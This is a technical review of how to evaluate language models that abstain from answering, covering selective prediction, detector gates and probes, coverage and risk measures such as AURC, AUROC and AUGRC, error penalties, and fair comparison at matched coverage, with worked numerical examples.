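# Offline and Live Evaluation of Language Models That Abstain

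## What is being tested when a model may decline to answer

Selective prediction means answering some inputs and abstaining on the rest, to make fewer errors on the ones answered. The idea is decades older than language models, but it suits them well because they produce fluent answers to almost any question, even when the answer is wrong. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. A system might abstain because the question has no clear answer, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because answering would conflict with human values. Selective prediction mostly concerns gaps in the model's knowledge. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon is also abstention, but evaluators don't judge that refusal by whether the answer would have been correct.

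When a system can decline to answer, a single accuracy figure is not enough to describe its performance. The figure depends on how many questions the system answered, which questions people sent, and how well the system chose which to skip.

### The parts of a gated system

The standard description comes from work on classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(h, g)$ with a threshold $\tau$. The predictor $h$ gives an answer $h(x)$ to the input $x$, and $g$ gives a score. The system outputs the answer if the score is at least $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. With a language model, $h$ is the model and $g$ is a detector, meaning anything that scores a question or an answer for how likely the model is to be right. A gate is a detector with a threshold.

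Some detectors are simple, such as the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Others draw several answers to the same question and count how often they agree. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes the score from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model produces its output. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) built a probe for a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They average the hidden states over the words of the answer and fit a logistic regression to the result. Fitting it takes a few hundred graded examples and doesn't change the model.

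At a given threshold, a gate's coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for a different quantity, the share of cases whose prediction set contains the right answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the detector tends to score correct answers higher than wrong ones, raises selective accuracy. Selective accuracy at a given coverage depends only on the order of the scores. At 80% coverage, for example, the gate passes the top-scoring 80% of answers, whatever their scores are.

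Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and would get 600 of them right. A gate lets 800 answers through, of which 560 are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Withheld | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The gate withholds 200 of the 1,000 answers, 160 of them wrong and 40 right. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 70%, while the number of correct answers delivered falls from 600 to 560. Withholding 200 answers at random would leave about 480 right out of 800, so accuracy would stay at about 60%. A perfect detector would keep all 600 right answers, for an accuracy of 75%. Rabanser and Papernot give a general formula for this maximum, which is the model's accuracy on all questions divided by coverage, or 100% if coverage is no higher than that accuracy. The gate therefore achieves two thirds of the possible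 gain in accuracy at this coverage.

### Where the reject option comes from

Automatic character recognition had the same problem in the 1950s, since a machine could either misread a doubtful character or reject it. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

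The rule follows from assigning a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and some amount $t$ in between to a rejection. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should reject whenever $1 - p$ is greater than $t$. Under the same penalties, the gate in the example adds $200t$ by withholding 200 answers and removes 160 by avoiding 160 errors, so it is worth having as long as $t$ is below 0.8.

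Chow's rule needs the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and language models' probabilities can be very inaccurate. When Yadav and colleagues swapped letters in maths problems, their main model's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, while its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. One solution is to train a separate model to make the decision. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared a threshold on a character classifier's strongest output with a second neural network. The second network, trained on all of the classifier's outputs to accept or reject, did much the same job as a probe does now.

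*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) focuses on the trade-off between coverage, defined as the average of the selection function over the incoming data, and risk, defined as the average loss on the accepted samples. It also describes a reject option in which the user sets a limit on errors, say 2%, and seeks the highest coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, as distinct from Chow's cost-based model. It is the more natural choice for anyone who can state a tolerable error rate but cannot assign a cost to abstaining. El-Yaniv and Wiener also warn that a classifier that rejects everything has zero risk. Selective accuracy is therefore close to meaningless when reported without coverage.

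### Models that decline by themselves

A gate sits outside the model, but many models also abstain without one because their training or prompt leads them to reply "I don't know". This self-abstention is harder to test because it usually leaves no answer to grade and no threshold to adjust. With a gate, a tester can grade the withheld answers, which is how one would learn that 40 of the 200 in the example were right. The tester can also work out what a different threshold would have done.

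Models do not reliably follow a threshold written into the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested this with open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions. An extra line in the prompt made the models abstain more often, but their abstentions still did not follow the stated threshold.

How well an instruction to abstain works also depends on the model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions on which the correct behaviour was always to abstain. When told to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo did so on only 62. A gate outside the model produced 98 to 100 abstentions with each of the three. These models are old, and because every question called for abstention, the test could not show whether the gate abstains too often.

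Training a model to judge its own ability can change the answers it gives. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. Models trained by the simplest method, on bare labels, kept an average of 33.7% of their original maths performance, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept roughly all of it. Using a separate probe leaves the answers unchanged by design, but in these experiments the probe predicted the models' ability less accurately than the models trained with reinforcement learning did.

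A fair comparison between a gate and a prompted model should vary only the decision whether to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) comes close to this on its single-turn questions. Both systems receive the same items, and when the probe fires, the gated system prints the same fixed abstention message that the prompted model uses.

### Five stages of testing

A gate can go through five stages of testing, each closer to ordinary use than the one before.

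1. Cross-validation on stored answers. The tester splits a set of graded answers into parts, fits the detector on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part.
2. A frozen gate on held-out stored answers. The tester fixes the detector and the threshold, then applies them to stored answers that played no role in the fitting.
3. An end-to-end run. The model writes new answers, often to benchmark questions, and the gate reads each one and passes or withholds it.
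4. Shadow running on real traffic. The gate scores what the model writes for actual users and logs its decisions, but every answer goes out regardless.
5. A gate that acts on traffic. Some users now get an abstention where they would have got an answer, usually on a small share of traffic to begin with.

Yadav and colleagues tested one probe on held-out prompts and then in an end-to-end run. They chose its layer and settings by cross-validation on 200 maths prompts with scrambled letters. On 400 held-out prompts, answering the top-scoring half gave 50.5% accuracy, against 42.5% for a gate based on the model's own confidence and 37.2% for answering everything. In the end-to-end run, on 40 further prompts, the gate let through 28 answers, of which 15 were right (53.6%), against 20 out of 40 (50.0%) for answering everything. With one more wrong answer in place of a right one, there would have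 been no gain. The threshold was meant to let through 50% of answers but let through 70%. Yadav and colleagues claim only that the run shows the frozen probe can drive a working gate outside the code that fitted it.

Shadow running can expose faults that a small stored test set would miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for a language-model agent in production. The checker raised no false alarms on its four clean offline cases, but on its first day in shadow mode it raised one on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeat. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. That is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real errors the checker would miss.

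Testing changes from passive to active when a gate moves from shadow running to acting on its decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this change for control systems. In shadow mode, the existing controller still makes every decision, whereas an A/B test sends a fraction of users through the new one. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests using about ten percent of traffic for such a trial and returning automatically to the old system if the results get worse.

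Cross-validation and testing a frozen gate on held-out answers are offline evaluation, since the gate's decisions have no effect. Live evaluation in the strict sense requires a gate that processes new outputs and whose decisions take effect. Decisions do take effect in an end-to-end run, but usually without users. Because a shadow run processes user traffic without applying the gate's decisions, only a gate that acts on traffic provides live evaluation with real users.

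Papers use "live" or "online" more loosely, for any test on fresh outputs. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) uses "online" to mean that the model writes its own responses to benchmark questions, while *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses it for production monitoring and A/B tests. The label alone therefore does not help much in interpreting a result. For the larger of the two models in *SingProbe*, the detector's average AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one) was 0.80 on stored responses and 0.73 on fresh ones. But the two tests used different datasets, so the drop may have nothing to do with running live. It is better to ask where the questions came from and whether anybody's answer changed.

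### Four sources of a gain

An increase in a system's selective accuracy has four possible causes, which can occur together: better selection, lower coverage, an easier mix of questions, and a change in the answers themselves.

Better selection means that the system answers the same number of questions from the same set, but is better at choosing ones it will get right. In the 1,000-question example, this could raise accuracy from 70% to at most 75%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of this kind on stored answers. At 70% coverage, a detector that included hidden states reached 92.6% accuracy, against 88.4% for one that used only surface features. At 95% coverage, the difference was within noise.

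Lower coverage raises accuracy on the answered questions even if the detector hasn't improved. If the gate in the example answered only its 500 highest-scoring questions, perhaps 400 of those answers would be right. Accuracy would be 80%, but users would receive 160 fewer correct answers than before. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), selective accuracy on a set of school maths problems was 0.92 when the system abstained on 10% of attempts and 0.99 when it abstained on 90%, using the same method. Coverage can also fall when the threshold is fixed, because fewer answers pass it if the scores drift downwards.

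An easier question mix can be harder to spot, because coverage may rise along with accuracy. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions were easy and half were hard. The gate let through 450 easy questions, of which the model got 378 right, and 350 hard ones, of which it got 182 right. Next month three quarters of the questions are easy, but the answer rate and accuracy for each kind stay the same. The model now answers 850 questions and gets 658 right, so coverage rises from 80% to 85% and accuracy from 70% to 77%, although neither the model nor the gate has improved.

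Answers often change when one system both edits the model and abstains. Luo and He (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, add a small network that alters a model's hidden states to improve its answers, and a separate score that triggers abstention. On a reasoning test, their smallest model rose from 0.38 to about 0.75 on a measure that credits both correct answers and correct abstentions. But editing the hidden states had by itself raised ordinary accuracy from 51% to 73%, so the combined figure cannot show how well the system abstains. The same confusion can arise when a developer simply swaps in a newer model. If the new model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right and 200 of its answers are withheld at random, it will deliver about 560 right answers out of 800. That is the same 70% accuracy that the gate in the example reached by selecting which answers to withhold.

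## Measures of accuracy and coverage

Some measures describe a gate at one threshold, while others summarise a detector over all possible thresholds. They can rank systems differently, so it helps to know how each is calculated.

One example illustrates all the measures in this section. A model answers ten questions, and a detector scores each answer. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The model's accuracy on all ten is 60%.

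### Measures at one threshold

Suppose a gate faces $N$ questions and lets through the $k$ highest-scoring answers, of which $E_k$ are wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk } r_k = \frac{E_k}{k}, \qquad \text{generalised risk } g_k = \frac{E_k}{N}.$$

For the ten answers, each possible cut-off gives these values:

| Answers let through | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
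|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Generalised risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed generalised risk because selective risk leaves out the questions that the system rejects. Generalised risk equals coverage times selective risk. If a system answers four of ten questions and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 0.25 and its generalised risk is 0.1. Answering a fifth question correctly lowers selective risk to 0.20 but leaves generalised risk at 0.1, because users still receive one wrong answer. Generalised risk never falls as coverage rises, so it, like selective risk, means little without a coverage figure.

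An evaluator can also fix either coverage or risk and report the other. Risk at fixed coverage is $r_k$ at the cut-off where $k/N$ equals the chosen coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. In the example, risk at 80% coverage is 0.25.

Coverage at fixed risk is the largest $k/N$ for which $r_k$ is at most a limit $\alpha$. With a limit of 20%, the example allows six answers, or 60% coverage. Selective risk can rise or fall as coverage grows, so every cut-off needs to be checked. A search that started with the top answer and stopped at the first breach of the limit would accept only three answers and report 30% coverage.

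### Measures over all thresholds

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer on top} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{right answers} \times \text{wrong answers}}.$$

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place scores above three right ones, and the wrong answer in seventh place scores above one. The other 20 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833.

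AUROC compares detectors fairly only when they score the same answers. If two models answer the same questions differently, their answers form different test sets, and one set may be easier to sort into right and wrong. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often make such comparisons anyway.

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. The usual estimate is the average selective risk over all cut-offs:

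$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k.$$

For the ten answers, this gives 0.189. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this formula, whereas *Knowing When Not to Answer* joins the points of the curve with straight lines and takes the area underneath, which would give 0.169 here. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but on a small set two AURC values are comparable only if both are calculated the same way. Some papers instead report the area under the accuracy curve, which is one minus AURC.

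AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the detector. A perfect detector would put the six right answers first and would still have an AURC of 0.113, because four of the ten answers are wrong. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*} = 0.189 - 0.113 = 0.076.$$

Excess AURC, as Rabanser and Papernot note, is the area between the system's accuracy-coverage curve and that of a perfect detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) also divides this excess by the difference between the AURC of a random order and that of a perfect one, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, here 0.4. The difference is therefore 0.287, and the normalised value is 0.076/0.287, or 0.264. These corrections are meant to measure the detector independently of the model's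 accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite several findings that excess AURC still varies with it.

AUGRC is the area under the generalised-risk curve, calculated with straight lines between the points and starting from $g_0 = 0$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{g_{k-1}+g_k}{2}.$$

For the ten answers this is 0.12. Traub and colleagues derive an identity that provides a check:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\times\text{acc}\times(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

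With AUROC at 20/24 and accuracy at 0.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.08, which gives an AUGRC of 0.12. Averaging the ten generalised risks would instead give 0.14, and the identity would not hold. A perfect detector would have an AUGRC of 0.08, equal to the second term, and a random one would have an AUGRC of 0.20. AUGRC is the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher score.

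Which measure to use depends on the decision:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many questions get an answer at all? | Coverage |
| How far can a user trust an answer that got through? | Selective risk at the threshold in use |
| How many wrong answers will users receive per 1,000 questions? | Generalised risk at the threshold in use |
| Which gate is best if staff can take over only a fixed share of questions? | Risk at fixed coverage |
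| How many questions can the system answer within an error limit? | Coverage at fixed risk |
| Which of two detectors sorts the same answers better? | AUROC |
| Which combination of model and detector is better if nobody has chosen a threshold yet? | AUGRC, or AURC if errors among the top-scoring answers matter most |
| How far is the detector from the best possible order on this model's answers? | Excess AURC |

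AUROC and the risk-based measures don't always favour the same detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* compared two versions of a likelihood score on ten sets of questions. One version had the better normalised excess AURC on seven sets, tied on two and was slightly worse on one. The differences in AUROC were small, and each version did better on some sets.

### Why AURC gives early errors extra weight

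A wrong answer in place $t$ counts towards the selective risk at every cut-off from $t$ onwards. At cut-off $k$ it is one of $k$ answers, so it adds $1/k$ to the risk. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{t}+\frac{1}{t+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

In the example, the wrong answer in fourth place contributes 0.110, more than half of the total, while the one in last place contributes 0.010. Moving a wrong answer from first place to second would lower AURC by 0.1, but moving one from ninth to tenth would lower it by only 0.011. Each move down by one place lowers AUGRC by the same amount, $1/N^2$, or 0.01 here.

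*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding weights for a very large set of answers. If a share $G$ of all answers score no higher than a given answer, an error on that answer has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. These weights average 1. An error at the median score has a weight of 0.69, and one at the boundary of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. The paper also shows that AURC calculated from a finite sample is generally biased, but the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows.

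The extra weight can reverse a comparison. Suppose one detector ranks the ten answers as one wrong, six right, three wrong, and a second ranks them as three right, four wrong, three right. The first has an AUROC of 0.75 and the second 0.50, which is no better than chance. But the second has the better AURC (0.307 against 0.358, where lower is better) because the first detector's top-ranked answer is wrong. AUGRC, where lower is also better, ranks the detectors in the same order as AUROC, with 0.14 for the first and 0.20 for the second.

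Whether AURC is wrong here depends on how people will use the detector. At 30% coverage, the detector with the worse AUROC lets through no wrong answers, while one in three of the answers the other lets through are wrong. Someone who knows the detector will run at 30% coverage should prefer the one with the worse AUROC, but risk at fixed coverage would show this more directly than AURC does.

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

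1. Task alignment: it should depend both on how often the model is right and on how well the detector sorts the answers.
2. Monotonicity: if either of these improves and the other stays the same, the measure should improve.
3. Ranking interpretability: it should reflect how far the order is from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
4. Flexibility in the score: it should work with any confidence score, including one from outside the model.
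5. Flexibility in the error: it should work with measures of error other than right or wrong.

By their analysis, AURC fails the requirements of monotonicity and ranking interpretability, and AUROC fails task alignment because the model's accuracy doesn't affect it. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 or 0), fails monotonicity because it also depends on whether the probabilities are realistic. AUGRC meets all five requirements, which is unsurprising because the same researchers wrote the list and designed the measure.

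Their experiment is more persuasive. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six image-classification datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, and the top three differed on five of the six. Each ranking was stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, AURC was better for a method that had lower accuracy and ranked its predictions less well. The cause was a few errors with very high confidence scores. Of the better method's 446 errors, four produced the peaks in its risk curve up to about 27% coverage. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

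Language-model evaluations could easily have the same problem. An automatic grader might reject a correct answer because of its wording. The detector may well have given that answer a high score, in which case AURC will count it as a serious error. A reasonable precaution is to regrade by hand the highest-scoring answers marked wrong before comparing AURC values.

The choice of measure doesn't always change which method scores best. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), the proposed training method had the best average on all three models tested, under both AUGRC and the accuracy version of AURC.

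### Putting a price on errors

None of these measures includes a judgement of how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Chow's penalties do include it, and they can be restated as points: 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining on average when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

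The best cut-off for the ten answers therefore depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Best number of answers | Points at that number | Points for answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 or 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 3 | −30 |

(These are the best cut-offs in hindsight; a real gate needs a threshold chosen on other answers.)

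With no penalty for errors, the required confidence is zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Ordinary accuracy benchmarks work this way, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that they reward unwarranted guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in each benchmark's instructions, with a matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) It concedes that a penalty based on real harm would be impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection applies less to evaluations of a single product.

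Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same scoring on a different scale. For a required confidence of $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. The average score per question, or utility, is then

$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau).$$

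Utility is positive only if selective accuracy is higher than $\tau$. Otherwise, it would be better to answer nothing.

One experiment compared two gates on the same answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model. One gate used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, and the other used a separately trained selector. On 2,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, with results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 combined, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector again had higher utility than the other gate, but its utility was still below zero. Always abstaining would have scored better than either gate, which a comparison of only the two gates would not have shown.

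Using a single penalty has two drawbacks. First, it describes only one operating point, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes, so the result may not hold for users who mind errors more or less. Second, a higher score may not come from better abstention, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares risk at matched coverage instead. With a penalty of 1, the best possible gate setting in the example earns 4 points, but a better model that answered all ten questions and got seven right would also earn 4. The score fairly summarizes how useful each system is to its user, but it doesn't show which one abstains well.

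Estienne and colleagues argue in detail for returning to explicit costs without choosing a single one. They object to AURC mainly because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave its best answer 99% confidence and its worst 98% could have the same AURC as one whose probabilities were accurate. But a user who wants the model to answer only above 90% confidence could apply that threshold directly to the accurate probabilities, while the first detector would accept every answer.

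Estienne and colleagues' measure, ECUAS, calculates the loss to a user who applies Chow's rule to the stated probabilities, then adds up that loss over all possible penalties for abstaining, with weights set by a number $n$. For open-ended answers with $n = 1$, the total is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer given with confidence $q$ and $1+q^2$ for a wrong one, so the average is the error rate plus the Brier score. Confident errors are penalized far more with $n = 0$, where a wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a total loss of about 4.6, against 1.98 with $n = 1$. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ where accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences.

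A test of ECUAS used 455 TriviaQA questions, graded by hand because the automatic grades were often wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the test compared the probability the model assigned to its answer with a confidence figure the model stated in words. AURC was nearly the same for both, at 0.025 and 0.024 respectively. With $n = 0$, ECUAS was much lower, and therefore better, for the probability (0.272) than for the stated figure (0.462).

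How much this matters depends on how the threshold is set. If an operator picks it by trying cut-offs on graded answers, rescaling all the scores changes nothing, because the threshold can be rescaled with them. Estienne and colleagues accept that their measure may not suit that case. The measure is most useful when several users who weigh wrong answers against abstentions differently will apply their own thresholds to the same scores, because they need probabilities they can use without adjustment.

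### Why a high AUROC can fail at a strict error target

An operator who promises an error rate of at most 5% needs a gate that keeps to that limit on new questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested how well gates do this. They used small Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models on TriviaQA and two medical sets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set, and a language model graded the answers. They used 70% of the questions to fit the detectors, 15% to set the threshold and 15% to test the result, which left only 150 test questions for each model and set.

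One of their detectors was semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten further answers to the question are spread across groups with different meanings. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, which the gate treats as a sign of confidence. Another was a correctness probe, applied just before the model starts to answer. They also combined the two scores with a logistic regression.

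The better detector depended on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 against 0.750). The probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma at 0.752. Their scores were only moderately correlated, so combining them could improve detection.

Semantic entropy was weakest in what Phillips and colleagues call the confidently wrong regime, in which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, and no threshold can separate answers with identical scores. If 20% of the zero-entropy answers were wrong, for example, a gate based on entropy alone could not get its error rate below about 20% unless it abstained on every question. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, and the wrong ones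 often received higher risk scores.

To measure how well a gate keeps to its target, they set the threshold for a target error rate $\alpha$ and compared it with the selective risk $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ on the test questions. Target calibration error, or TCE, is the average gap over targets from 5% to 30%:

$$\text{TCE} = \operatorname{average}_{\alpha}\,\lvert R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\rvert.$$

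AUROC is a poor guide to TCE, as Gemma's results on TriviaQA show. Semantic entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but TCE was 0.215 for semantic entropy and 0.074 for the probe. The 0.215 is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across resamples of the data. For Qwen on the same set, the combined score had the highest AUROC of any detector, 0.910, but its TCE of 0.077 was higher than the 0.045 for semantic entropy alone, which had an AUROC of 0.844.

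A detector can have a high AUROC and still work poorly as a strict gate. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so a detector can score well by sorting the middle and bottom of its confidence ranking while leaving errors at the top, and a strict gate lets through only the top. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based gates never got below 15% errors at any useful level of coverage, and when they were tuned to stricter targets, their error rates were well above those targets. Gates that included the probe stayed closer to the targets.

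The model's accuracy also matters, and AUROC does not depend on it. Suppose a gate lets through 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 3% of the answers that get through will be wrong. If it is right only 17% of the time, 38% will be wrong, although the detector separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. Gemma was in a similar position on MedicalQA, where its accuracy was 17.3%. The combined score had a respectable AUROC of 0.789, but its TCE was 0.657, about what a gate would score if it answered nothing at any target.

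Thresholds set on a small sample are also unreliable. With 150 questions and 20% coverage, a 5% error target allows one error among 30 answers, so a single unusual answer can move the threshold a long way. The threshold needed to meet the target can also change when the questions or the model change, which this test did not cover.

Adding the probe to an entropy score improved both AUROC and TCE in most cases, though it did not reliably help semantic entropy on MedicalQA. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results might differ for larger models or longer answers. TCE scores an error rate five points below the target no better than one five points above it, which is a drawback for anyone with a strict error limit. A plot of actual against target error rates shows whether the actual rate was above or below the target.

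## Comparing systems that answer different numbers of questions

Suppose two gates filter the answers from the 1,000-question example, 600 of which are right. Gate A lets 800 through, of which 560 are right, and gate B lets 500 through, of which 400 are right. B's selective accuracy is 80% and A's is 70%, but 410 of A's 500 highest-scoring answers are right, so A is more accurate (82%) when both gates let 500 answers through.

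| | Answers let through | Right | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Gate B | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Gate A with a higher threshold | 500 | 410 | 82% |
| Random gate | 500 | about 300 | about 60% |

Anyone who wanted only 500 answers could raise A's threshold and get slightly better results than with B. B leads by ten points because its lower coverage adds twelve points and its worse selection subtracts two.

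A leads at 500 answers, but B could be the better gate at 800. A's next 300 answers include 150 right ones, which brings its total to 560. B has withheld 200 right answers, and it would match A's total if its next 300 answers included 160 of them. Because the better gate at 50% coverage may not be the better one at 80%, the comparison should use the coverage at which the system will run.

Scoring systems over all questions, including those they decline to answer, does not make them comparable. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of all questions, the first gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy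 on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

Any such score depends on the value given to an abstention. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while generalised risk counts it as a right one. Generalised risk can therefore improve even when a gate withholds answers at random. In the example, a gate that tossed a coin for each answer would cut the wrong answers from 400 to about 200.

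### How to match coverage

The remedy is to make both systems answer the same number of the same questions:

1. Choose the coverage before looking at the results.
2. Use the same questions for both systems, with one rule for outputs that nobody can grade.
3. Let each system answer exactly $k$ questions, where $k$ is the chosen coverage times the number of questions, rounded.
4. If several answers tie at the cut-off, pick among them at random without looking at which are right, and average the result over many draws.
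5. Resample the questions to get an interval for the difference.
6. Put a random gate and the cheapest available confidence score through the same steps.

The conclusion can depend on the coverage chosen. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) sorted models into tiers according to whether their confidence scores looked valid. At 70% coverage, selection raised accuracy by 3.1 points for models in the valid tier and lowered it by 0.8 points for those in the invalid tier. The difference among tiers was significant at 70% coverage (p = 0.038) but not at 50% (p = 0.508), so someone who chose the coverage after seeing the results could have reported either finding.

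Evaluators can also fix the error rate and compare coverage, but this cannot separate the systems if none of them reaches the chosen rate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared 15 languages on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The error rate stayed above 5% in every language at every threshold, so coverage at a 5% error rate was zero for all 15. At 50% coverage, however, the error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

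The rule for handling ungradable outputs can favour one system over another. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* kept only the questions on which every method produced a valid output. Most of the failures came from models that had not yet had the extra training, so counting failures as errors would have made the paper's own method look better. Dropping those questions is reasonable when comparing detectors, but an operator should count the failures because users will receive malformed answers too.

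### Tied scores

Many confidence scores take only a few values. If a detector draws five answers and counts how many agree, large groups of questions will have the same score. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers have the top score and 20 of those are wrong, while another 600 share the next score and 240 of those are wrong. A gate that must accept 500 answers takes the first 200 and then 300 of the tied 600. Selective risk would be 4% if the sorting happened to put the right answers first within the tied group, and 52% if it put the wrong ones first.

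Random tie-breaking gives the fair value, and *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, has an exact formula for it. Let $t$ answers score above the tied group, $a$ of them wrong, and let the group contain $g$ answers, $b$ of them wrong. If the gate takes $j$ answers from the group, then

$$\text{expected selective risk} = \frac{a + j\,b/g}{t+j}.$$

In the example, this is (20 + 300 × 240/600)/500, or 28%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* states that the usual formula for AURC assumes no ties. A tester should therefore apply the same correction at every cut-off before averaging.

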